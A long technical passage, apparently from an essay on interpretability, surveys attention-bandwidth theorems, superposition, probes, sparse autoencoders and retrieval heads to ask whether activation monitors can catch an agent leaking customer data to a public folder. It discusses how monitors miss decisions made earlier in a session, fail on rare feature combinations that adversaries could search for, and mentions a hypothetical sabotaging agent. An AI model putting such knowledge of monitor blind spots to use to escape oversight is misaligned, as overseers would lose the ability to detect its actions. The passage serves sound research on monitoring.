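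The theorem also applies only to a single layer, and a second layer removes the difficulty. The first layer can bring "Helen" to the position of the question, and the second can then use a query for Helen's profession. Similarly, suppose the agent's command in the billing trace names an alias, "archive". One file defines "archive" as the south folder, and another shows that the south folder is public. Two lookups in a row can link the alias to a public folder, and a model with dozens of layers has room for many more.

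### Why pairs are easy to match and triples are hard

Some questions depend on whether facts fit together. Sanford and colleagues studied this with a task in which each token holds a whole number. For every token, the layer must decide whether some token's number, added to its own, gives a multiple of a fixed number *M*. One head of dimension 3 can do it. The construction treats each number as an angle on a circle and uses the score

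$$S_{ij} = c\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (x_i + x_j)}{M}\right)$$

The score is highest exactly when the two numbers add up to a multiple of *M*. A dot product of short vectors can compute this score because $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$. An extra blank token receives the weight when nothing matches. The constant *c* must be large enough to separate a match from a near miss. If *M* is one million, *c* would have to be in the hundreds of billions, so a trained model would more plausibly use extra dimensions. Attention is still well suited to matching pairs, since every score compares one token with one other.

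For triples, the layer must decide whether the current token's number and those of two other tokens add up to a multiple of *M*, but no attention score depends on two earlier tokens at once. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer fails on long texts unless the product of head count, head dimension and precision grows almost in proportion to text length. In the proof, Alice and Bob each hold candidates for one member of the triple, and finding a match would solve the same bit-comparison problem as in the lower bound for sparse averaging.

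Triples are easier to find when there is a hint about which tokens belong together. If two members of the triple are always neighbours, a first layer can add up each neighbouring pair, and a second layer can match the sums as in the pair task. If all three lie within *K* tokens of each other, one head of dimension about $K \log N$ is enough for a text of *N* tokens. Ordinary text contains many such hints, such as a folder name that several commands share. A hard case would be three file fragments among thousands that form a working program only when all three are combined, with nothing in any two of them to show they belong together.

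### The bounded attention prefix oracle

The theorems so far describe a single layer, while real models have dozens. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, therefore set the layers aside and modelled only the flow of information from earlier tokens to later ones. Their model is the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It splits the input $x_1 \dots x_n$ after some token *k* into a prefix and a suffix, and it has three components, each with unlimited computing power:

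- The prefix oracle *f* sees only the prefix and summarises it in *a* bits. It stands for what a transformer computes at early positions before later tokens arrive.
- The attention function *g* sees the suffix and picks tokens from the prefix, judging each one separately. At most *b* of the tokens it picks get through, and if it picks more, the method has to work whichever *b* they are.
- The suffix oracle *h* sees the suffix, the *a* bits and the *b* tokens with their positions, and produces the answer.

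Schnabel and colleagues call *a* the prefix bandwidth and *b* the attention bandwidth. A BAPO solves a problem only if it gives the right answer for every input, wherever the input is split. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. Recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size summary instead of the earlier tokens, have only the prefix bandwidth. The table gives the best known methods, with invented examples from coding sessions.

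| Problem | Example | Bandwidth that is enough | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Is the south folder public? | 0 bits, 1 token | easy |
| Equality | Are two copies of a file identical? | 1 bit, 1 token | easy |
| Pair matching | Does an earlier refund cancel the last charge? | 0 bits, 1 token | easy |
| Majority | Did more than half of the tests fail? | about $\log_2 n$ bits, 0 tokens | hard |
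| Triple matching | Do two earlier payments and the last one add up to zero? | the whole prefix | hard |
| Graph reachability | Can customer data get to a public folder through a chain of copies? | the whole prefix | hard |

Lookup is easy because the suffix determines which token to fetch. To test equality, Alice alone would have to send her whole file, but the attention function can pick any token in the prefix that disagrees with its counterpart in the suffix, and one such mismatch is enough to show that the files differ. The single summary bit covers the case in which both mismatched tokens are already in the prefix.

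For majority, no single token determines the answer, so the prefix oracle has to pass on a count, which needs more bits as the input grows. Reachability is harder still, because the computation at an early position can't depend on the start and end points, which appear later, in the suffix. For a graph with *m* connections, Schnabel and colleagues proved the bandwidth must grow at least roughly as the cube root of *m*. They suspect the true requirement is higher.

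### How two inputs collide

The hardness proofs resemble the argument about Alice's 999 bits. For example, suppose the prefix is 8 test results, each marked 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. There are nine possible failure counts, from 0 to 8, but a 3-bit summary has only eight values, so at least two counts must share a summary. If 3 and 5 share one, and the suffix is 8 more results with 5 failures, the totals are 8 and 10 out of 16. More than half of the tests failed only in the second case. The suffix oracle receives the same summary and suffix in both cases, so it gives the same answer and must be wrong in one of them.

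Attention could still reveal the difference between the two prefixes by retrieving a token on which they differ. To prevent this, the proof adds many tokens that both prefixes share, chosen so that the attention function selects at least *b* of them for every suffix in the construction. The *b* tokens that attention retrieves can then be identical for both prefixes. For the majority function, this works even if *b* grows almost as fast as the input length.

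Schnabel and colleagues extended the proofs to BAPOs with several rounds of attention, graded attention scores and access to the suffix. Majority, triple matching and reachability remain hard for any fixed number of rounds.

"Hard" here means that the number of bits needed grows with context length, but that growth can be slow. Determining the majority among 140,000 tokens takes an 18-bit count, while a single attention head of dimension 128 can carry roughly 2,000 bits to a position. Limited capacity therefore can't explain why a language model would fail at majority. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that trained models have a much smaller "effective bandwidth" than their architecture allows, but they don't know why.

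### What happened when researchers tested language models

In 2025, Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of each, all without written reasoning. They used inputs of about 6, 50, 100 and 200 items, with 100 test cases per length. Most models did well on lookup and equality at every length, and somewhat worse on pair matching. On majority, triple matching and reachability, accuracy fell quickly, and at length 200 no model did better than the 50% expected from guessing. (With 100 cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.)

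The same pattern appeared in more natural tasks. The models could find the one negative review in a list of hotel reviews much more reliably than they could decide whether most reviews were positive. They also struggled to follow a variable through a chain of assignments in Python, which is a form of reachability. These results are for answers given immediately, without written reasoning. Written reasoning removes the bandwidth limit in theory, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) studies how much reasoning such problems need.

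Later experiments gave the theory much less support. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), co-written by two of BAPO's originators, tested seven theories of what transformers can do, including BAPO. It evaluated five pretrained language models without reasoning on 17 tasks and counted a task as solved if the best model reached 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at a size of 128. The models solved only two tasks, both of which amount to finding a single item in a list.

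BAPO's predictions matched 8 of the 17 results. The models failed at all six tasks that BAPO classes as hard, but they also failed at nine of the eleven it classes as easy, including lookup. A rule that called every task hard would have been right 15 times. The six correct predictions of failure are therefore weak evidence that limited bandwidth caused those failures.

Altabaa and colleagues found stronger evidence against that explanation by training small four-layer transformers on one task at a time. The transformers learned majority at every size up to 256, and some trained only on sizes up to 32 still got it right at 256. Real attention can spread its weight evenly and compute the share of ones directly, whereas a BAPO can only pick individual tokens. The BAPO model was wrong in the opposite direction on parity (whether the number of ones is odd). Parity is easy for a BAPO because one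 bit summarises any prefix, but the small transformers barely learned to fit even their training examples.

The pretrained models failed at majority and lookup, which much smaller transformers can learn, so their failures must come at least partly from training or from how they represent the input. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested. BAPO is still useful for estimating how much information from the prefix a question requires, but it doesn't reliably predict which questions a model will answer correctly.

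### More layers, more precision and easier inputs

The proofs for one layer invite the objection that depth solves the problem. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a task that does require depth. It is a chain of lookups in which each result helps determine the next lookup. They proved that a model with *L* layers fails at a chain of *L* steps if

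$$H \, d_h \, p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where *n* is the length of the prompt. A model with $L+1$ layers can solve the same task at a very small size. The proof uses the fact that early positions cannot see later ones. Layer by layer, it finds a large set of early inputs that all look the same from the later positions.

This theorem is important because it doesn't rest on any unproven conjecture. According to *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026), it is the only such lower bound for several layers. But its exponent shrinks so fast as layers are added that the theorem doesn't constrain models in use. For two layers, the right side is $n^{1/256}$. With 128 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least $2^{4608}$ tokens.

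Other results for deep models depend on conjectures. Peng and colleagues showed that a transformer with any fixed number of layers must fail at reachability on long enough inputs, unless a widely believed conjecture about computer memory is false, but they don't say how long the inputs must be. Sanford and colleagues conjecture, with an informal argument, that triple matching requires a large transformer even when it has many layers. Models may also learn much less than their depth allows. The four-layer transformers of Altabaa and colleagues learned a single lookup by content at every input size. They learned a chain of two lookups only for the shortest inputs, and didn't learn a chain of three at all.

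Higher precision can also get around a bound that counts bits. If numbers could have unlimited digits, a head could encode the whole early part of the context in the digits of one number. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) proves that even then, one layer cannot compose functions if its dimension and the network that processes its output both stay small. Without a limit on its size, that network could decode the digits and compute anything from them. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) shows that an attention layer with *k* heads and no such network can compute the parity of *k* bits but not of $k+1$, whatever its dimension and precision.

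Developers often run models with numbers of only 16, 8 or even 4 bits to save memory and time. Lower precision can reduce what a layer can compute. Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that, for every precision *p*, there is a version of the equality test that one layer can compute with *p* bits per number but not with $p-1$.

I think the objection most relevant to monitoring is that theorems like these concern the worst case. Faye needs 264,000 bits because each of 18,600 people could have any of 18,600 professions. If she had a list of 18,600 folders and exactly ten were public, about 120 bits would be enough to identify those ten. Agents mostly work with more regular material like this.

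The bounds also overestimate how much attention can pass on, because they allow Faye to use the best possible encoding of her list. A real head can send only its two sums, which encode a long list poorly. Peng and colleagues gave examples of language models that failed to combine facts from lists far shorter than the theorem requires. Counting bits can therefore show that a task is impossible for one layer, but not that a trained model will succeed at a task.

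### From a limit on the model to a limit on the monitor

Information that doesn't reach a position is unavailable there to both the model and the monitor. The model predicts each token from the final activation at the position before it. If that activation is the same whether north or south is the public folder, the model gives "south" the same probability in both cases, so its choice of south cannot depend on which folder is public.

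Information theory makes this exact. Let *F* be the fact about which folder is public, *X* the activation from which the model predicts the name, and *A* the name it writes. Apart from chance, *F* can influence *A* only through *X*, so

$$I(F;A) \le I(F;X)$$

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If each folder is equally likely to be public and the agent always picks the public one, its choice reveals one bit about *F*. The activation must then contain at least that bit. A limit on the model is therefore not by itself a blind spot of the monitor, because an agent cannot act on a fact that never reached it.

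The bit may still be hard for a monitor to use. The activation could contain it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the bit could arrive in a layer after the one the probe reads. The agent may also have made its decision earlier. Suppose it notices at token 61,000 that south is public and writes "use south for exports" in its notes. At token 140,000, it only has to copy the name from the notes, so the activations there need not contain the reason for the choice. A monitor would have to find that reason in the activations around token 61,000.

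The monitor's question can also require more information than the agent needs for its next step, as with the three separate copies. Recognising a leak through a chain of folders requires solving a reachability problem, which the agent doesn't have to do to choose the next copy. The inequality guarantees that the activations contain what the agent uses for each step, but not that any single activation contains the monitor's answer.

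The agent could also expose the customers' data by accident, if it never retrieves the configuration line and picks south by chance. A monitor that reads only the activations at the command can't detect this mistake. A monitor that also read the configuration line at token 60,000, and stored it until the command, could still catch the leak. Limits on the model's bandwidth therefore matter more to a developer who wants to catch careless mistakes than to one who mainly fears deliberate sabotage.

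## How much can be read from a single activation vector?

If the agent in the billing trace picks the south folder because it is public, the activation from which the model predicts "south" must contain that fact. A simple probe may still be unable to read it.

### Different prompts give different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same activation at the last token. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective. For any two prompts, the proof considers how the squared distance between their last-token activations depends on the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume,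 just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. It can't be zero everywhere, because some parameter settings give the two prompts different activations, for example one in which a head attends to the first token where they differ. Random initial parameters therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation, and training by gradient descent keeps that probability at zero.

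The researchers then looked for collisions in real models. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two within a millionth of each other. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions. They conclude that missing information is not why probes fail.

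That conclusion is too strong for long contexts because the proof assumes exact real numbers, while a vector of 5,120 numbers at 16 bits each holds only 81,920 bits. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible texts of 4,828 tokens than possible vectors, and some of those texts must share a vector. Most of them are gibberish, so this count doesn't prove that two meaningful texts would share one. Even a unique vector wouldn't make the prompt easy to read, just as a file's checksum is practically unique but nobody can read the file's contents from it.

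Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the activations at every position of one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed activation, then repeats this at each later position. On prompts of 20 tokens, it got every token right. But at each position, the algorithm has already recovered all the earlier tokens and uses the activation only to identify the current one. This is much easier than recovering a configuration line from an activation 80,000 tokens later. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only in an input-restricted sense. A search among arbitrary inputs for one that gives nearly the same output may return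 something that doesn't resemble the original at all.

### How much text fits into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured capacity more directly. They put one extra vector in front of a model's input and left the model unchanged. For each text, they adjusted this vector by gradient descent until the model reproduced the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, they could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from novels with at least 99% accuracy.

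Part of that success comes from the model's ability to predict English text. With random words, where prediction hardly helps, the limit was 792 tokens, and the vector increased the number of correctly predicted tokens by 623 on average. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has enough bits to hold about 3,860 random tokens, so the gain of 623 is roughly 16% of the theoretical capacity.

This is an upper bound on what models do in ordinary use, because an optimiser tuned the input vector separately for each text, whereas a model computes its activations in a single pass. Kuratov and colleagues note that when a network does the compression, it usually fits no more than ten tokens into each vector without loss. Their experiment also used an entire 8-billion-parameter model to reconstruct the text one token at a time, while a linear probe computes only one weighted sum.

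### When long inputs become almost identical

Two activations can differ by too little for a computer to tell them apart. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence after its last token was repeated once more. They proved that the two last-token activations become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if the model's information about positions fades with distance. This happens because attention heads average values, and the average of a thousand identical values is the same as the average of a thousand and one.

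In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference between the activations for two such strings of ones was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 digits. The difference also shrank with varied digits, but more slowly. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the activations well apart. The effect also appeared in Gemini 1.5's answers. When the researchers asked it for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

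Rounding makes this worse. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over 140,000 tokens, one token supplies 0.0007% of the average, and rounding can erase its contribution.

These results are compatible with injectivity, which only requires that the distance between different prompts' vectors isn't exactly zero. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts rose with length at first and then levelled off. But they sampled the prompts from web pages, books and code, so most pairs differed almost everywhere. The pairs that collapse differ in only one token. Two versions of the billing trace, one in which north is public and one in which south is, would also differ in only a token or two. Their text is varied, though, and a head can attend to the configuration line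 instead of averaging over everything. Collapse is a greater risk in repetitive material such as server logs, or when no head singles out the line.

Barbero and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how strongly the last activation can respond to an earlier token. The bound adds up the products of attention weights along every route from that token to the final position, and earlier tokens have more routes. This may help explain why models often retrieve facts well from the start of a prompt. More routes allow a stronger response but don't guarantee one.

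### Interference between overlapping features

Even when an activation contains a fact, other facts in the same vector can make it harder for a monitor to detect. A model may need to represent millions of features, such as "this text is French" or "this line contains a password", in a few thousand dimensions. It can do so through superposition, in which features have overlapping directions.

In a small example, each activation has two numbers, and there are three features. "Copies a file" has the direction (1, 0), "involves customers" has (0, 1), and "contains a password" has (0.7, 0.7). The activation is the sum of the active features' directions. A probe for passwords multiplies each number by 0.7 and adds the results.

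| Active features | Activation | Password probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Password | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 |
| Copy | (1, 0) | 0.7 |
| Copy and customers | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

Copying customer data without any password gives a higher reading than a password does. No other choice of weights or threshold fixes this. The activation for a password alone, (0.7, 0.7), lies on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a weighted sum changes evenly along a line. If the probe reads below the threshold at both ends, where there is no password, it also reads below the threshold at (0.7, 0.7) and misses the password. Yet the eight possible combinations of the three features give eight different activations, so a non-linear probe could identify every one.

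In the billing trace, a linear probe could read each fact about the folders but not whether the two matched. Here, interference from other features prevents the probe from reliably reading even a single feature.

Real activations have many more dimensions. Two random directions of length 1 in 5,120 dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{5120} \approx 0.014$, so one unrelated feature barely changes a probe's output. Interference becomes a problem when many features are active at once, because their small effects add up.

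### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a model needs to keep this interference small. Suppose there are *m* features with values $z_1, \dots, z_m$, of which at most *k* are active in any one activation. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions $a_j$:

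$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j a_j$$

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose reading is always within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the feature's true value. The reading is

$$b_i \cdot x = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

where the last sum is the interference. Researchers often treat the two properties as one, but a model can have the first without the second, as the password example shows.

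If the reader can use any method, it needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions to recover $k$ active features out of $m$. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. One method that achieves it, basis pursuit, finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed vector. Because it fits all the features together, one feature's contribution to the vector isn't counted as evidence for another.

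Linear decoding requires more dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to linearly decode any combination of *k* features out of *m*, and that at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ are necessary.

To show that $k^2 \log m$ is enough, they give each feature a random direction whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, and use the same direction as its probe. The chance that two such directions have a dot product larger than $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are about $m^2/2$ pairs, so if

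$$d = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(2\ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

then every pair stays below $\mu$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ keeps the interference from *k* features below $\varepsilon$, even if all of them push the reading in the same direction. The $k^2$ comes from the square of $\mu$.

The proof of the lower bound uses the rank of the $m \times m$ table of dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$. This rank is at most *d*, and the diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each probe has to respond to its own feature. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that such a table can't have a low rank if all its other entries are small. When *d* is too small, every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features must therefore contain a pair with a dot product above $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem then implies that there are so many such pairs that some probe has $2k$ features interfering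 with it. At least *k* of these push its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates those *k* features gives an error above $\varepsilon$.

The lower bound also applies when features are either on or off and the probe only has to put each one on the right side of a threshold. Adding an offset or a strictly increasing function, such as the $\sigma$ in a linear probe, doesn't change the bound.

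### Typical inputs are easier

The worst case requires an input whose active features all interfere in the same direction. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked what happens with a fixed set of active features and random directions. Some features then raise the reading and others lower it, so most of the interference cancels. For *k* active features, its typical size is $\sqrt{k/d}$ instead of growing in proportion to *k*. About $k \log m$ dimensions are enough, and the precise condition is

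$$d \ge \frac{2k}{(1-\alpha)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the tolerance set aside for noise and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure.

The difference is large for a width of 5,120 and a million features. Suppose that inactive features have the value 0 and active ones the value 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, a threshold halfway between can separate them. Allow a 1% chance of failure and set nothing aside for noise. Solving both conditions for *k* gives

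$$k_{\text{worst}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{2(2\ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})}} = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{5120}{64.5}} \approx 4.5$$

$$k_{\text{typical}} = \frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{2\ln(2m/\delta)} = \frac{5120 \times 0.25}{2 \times 19.1} \approx 33.5$$

The simple worst-case construction therefore allows 4 active features, and the typical-case bound allows 33. Both formulas give sufficient conditions that may not be necessary, so neither number is an exact limit. If half the tolerance is reserved for noise, the typical-case bound falls from 33 to 8.

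With 33 active features, the typical interference is about $\sqrt{33/5120} = 0.08$, far below 0.5. But among a million random directions, the 33 that most increase a given probe's reading together add almost 2 to it. A probe that is very reliable on ordinary text can therefore be badly wrong on one particular combination of features.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough comparison of how many dimensions linear and non-linear readers need, ignoring constant factors. With 100 of a million features active, a non-linear reader would need about 920 dimensions, while a linear reader would need about 20,000 in the worst case. Specifying which 33 of a million features are active takes about 535 bits, less than 1% of the bits in the vector.

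A monitor usually needs to read only one feature rather than a million, but it reads that feature at every token. For one probe at one token, Vompa's bound allows about 120 active features at a 1% chance of error. Keeping the chance of any error in a 200,000-token session at 1% lowers the limit to 36, about the same as for reading a million features once.

Vompa describes the link to real language models as speculative. The theorem assumes that feature directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. In trained models, features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This can make a probe more accurate in familiar cases and less accurate in unusual ones, such as Christmas in July. A trained model also has one fixed set of directions, so a combination of features that causes a probe to make an error will do so every time.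 A person who tries many prompts against a monitor is in effect searching for such combinations, so the worst case is more relevant to deliberate misuse than to an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### Why linear probes often work anyway

The model reads its own activations through weighted sums, because every attention head and feed-forward network begins by multiplying the vector by a matrix. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng point out that linear accessibility lets the next layer use a feature efficiently, so training may favor keeping important features easy to read. The lower bound also applies to all *m* features together, so a model could represent "this is a cyber-attack" in a direction that barely overlaps with other features, while thousands of less important features interfere with each other.

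Unlike a linear probe, the model can combine thousands of weighted sums in one layer, subtract the interference and read the improved result in the next layer. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this kind of iterative decoding, though how far language models actually do so is unknown. A model may therefore use features that no single weighted sum can separate at the probe's layer. A probe on a later layer might be able to read such a feature if the model has decoded it by then.

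Training a probe on labelled examples also helps, because the probe doesn't have to point in the same direction as the feature. Suppose "cat" and "happy" have overlapping directions. A probe for "cat" can still be exact if it is perpendicular to the direction for "happy" and responds to what remains of "cat". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show that a feature's direction and its best probe can even be almost perpendicular. The probe must not respond to *other* features, but training can only teach it to ignore those that vary in its examples. Training on short chats doesn't teach a probe to ignore features that appear only in long coding sessions.

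Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of failure with artificial data. The training examples contained features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3. A linear probe that was perfect on the training combinations failed when features 1 and 3 appeared together.

### Sparse autoencoders have similar limits

A developer may not know in advance which features to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns features from activations without labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values *f*, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

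$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A monitor can take the feature values as input instead of the raw activation.

In a standard SAE, the encoder takes one weighted sum per feature and sets the small results to zero. Vompa therefore counts it as a linear reader, subject to the same limits as a probe. In the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, SAEs also failed on new combinations of features. The researchers then replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that works out the active features for each activation separately in many small steps. FISTA didn't fix the problem when it used the directions the SAE had learned. With the true directions, which the researchers knew because they had generated the data, it recovered the features almost perfectly. The main problem was therefore the learned directions. On activations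 from Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true directions, FISTA with separately learned directions beat standard SAEs on all eight classification datasets.

Vompa tested SAEs with iterative encoders on Qwen3-4B by replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. A standard one-step encoder raised the prediction loss, normally 1.98, by 0.10. Matching pursuit, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next, raised it by only 0.04. Another iterative method, run for 16 steps, raised it by 0.13. All three SAEs reproduced about 99.9% of the variance in the activations. So an SAE can rebuild a vector almost exactly by the usual measure and still lose details that the model uses, and a monitor that reads only the SAE's features would lose them too.

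### Do longer contexts put more features into each activation?

The bounds depend on *k*, so session length would matter if later tokens had more active features. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways they vary, at each position across many texts. It rose steadily with position in two pretrained models but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics don't change over time. They take this as evidence that activations become denser, so that the number of concepts needed to explain them depends on context.

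The measure is only a proxy for *k*, because it compares activations from different texts at the same position, whereas *k* counts the features in one activation. Later activations can depend on more tokens than early ones, and the text before them is more varied. They could therefore vary in more ways even if every activation had the same number of active features.

There is also evidence that features remain in the activations after the tokens that triggered them. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a feature becomes active, later activations still point partly in its direction. This signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in texts assembled from unrelated sentences, and the rate varied widely between features. They then built an SAE that keeps a running value for each feature. At every token, it multiplies the old value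 by $\lambda_j$, a number between 0 and 1 learned separately for each feature *j*, and adds the new evidence multiplied by $1-\lambda_j$.

Most features were short-lived, but a small group of slow ones reflected things like the current subject. In a test on prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document are meant to take over an agent, the slow features kept the injection detectable over long contexts. But Luo and colleagues trained the SAE on sequences of 256 tokens and capped $\lambda_j$ at 0.999. At that value, a feature loses half its strength every 693 tokens, so almost nothing would remain of it after 80,000 tokens unless later text activated it again.

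Other measurements show little sign of continuing growth. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, measured how well they reconstruct activations at different positions. The error for attention-layer outputs in the 9-billion-parameter model rose with position but was almost flat after 100 tokens. The error for feed-forward layers peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. If features kept accumulating, the error would probably keep rising.

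Researchers don't seem to have published a direct count of active features in contexts as long as an agent session. If the count grew with context length, interference would grow too, because the model's width is fixed. Quadrupling the active features from 33 to 132 would double the typical interference in a vector of 5,120 numbers to 0.16. If the interference behaved like random noise, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would then give a false reading at about one token in a thousand, or nearly 200 times in a session of 200,000 tokens.

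## Can inspecting attention heads show what they carry across a long context?

If a researcher could see which attention head moved information from the configuration line to the copy command, and what that information was, they would know that south is public even if a probe couldn't read this from the crowded activation afterwards.

### Choosing where to look and what to copy

A head's four matrices work in two pairs. For the current token *i* and an earlier token *j*, the head computes a score $s_{ij}$ and a contribution $o_{ij}$:

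$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad o_{ij} = a_{ij}\; x_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight on token *j*. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to, and the second the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what it copies from them. The product of each pair has rank at most $d_h$, but the two products can act on completely different directions of the activations.

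Attention heads are appealing to inspect because there are relatively few of them. Llama 2 7B has 1,024, while a model may store millions of features. A researcher can also highlight the text according to a head's attention weights to see which tokens it attends to. This works well for some heads. For example, an induction head completes repeated phrases. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, the head attends from a later "Harry" to the earlier "Potter", and the model predicts "Potter".

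But the attention weights come from the QK circuit alone. At the copy command, a head could give 90% of its weight to the word "south" in the configuration file and copy only the information that "south" is a folder name. Another head with the same weights could copy the information that the folder is public.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) gave models texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens with one relevant sentence, and asked questions that the models could answer only by understanding that sentence, not by matching its words. They scored each head by how far its output $o_{ij}$ from the sentence pointed towards the correct answer token, minus its contribution from the rest of the text. In their illustration, the answer is "Yuki" and two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower". One has an attention weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to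 the score for "Yuki", while the other has a weight of only 0.08 and raises that score by 1.3.

They then disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, and the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0.000. When they chose 50 heads with an older method based on attention, the overlap fell only to 0.292. In a fairer comparison, they kept their own method but used attention weights instead of outputs, and the overlap fell to 0.148. In one of the six models, Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version found the more important heads. Measuring heads' outputs is therefore more reliable than measuring their attention, though not always better. It also requires the correct answer and the location of the relevant sentence, which are not available to a monitor.

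The token a head attends to may also not show where the information came from, because its activation can contain information copied from elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for browsing heads and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. In a long agent session, the fact about the south folder could similarly reach the command from a comma thousands of tokens after the configuration line.

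### Retrieval heads

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find the heads that matter in long texts. The researchers hid a sentence in unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model to repeat it. When the model wrote a token from the sentence, a head got credit if it attended most strongly to that same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score was the share of the sentence's tokens for which it got credit.

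Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. When the researchers switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model failed more than half of the tests, while switching off random heads did much less harm. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the text, where heads often put their attention when there is no relevant match. These results suggest a simple monitor that records what a few dozen heads retrieve.

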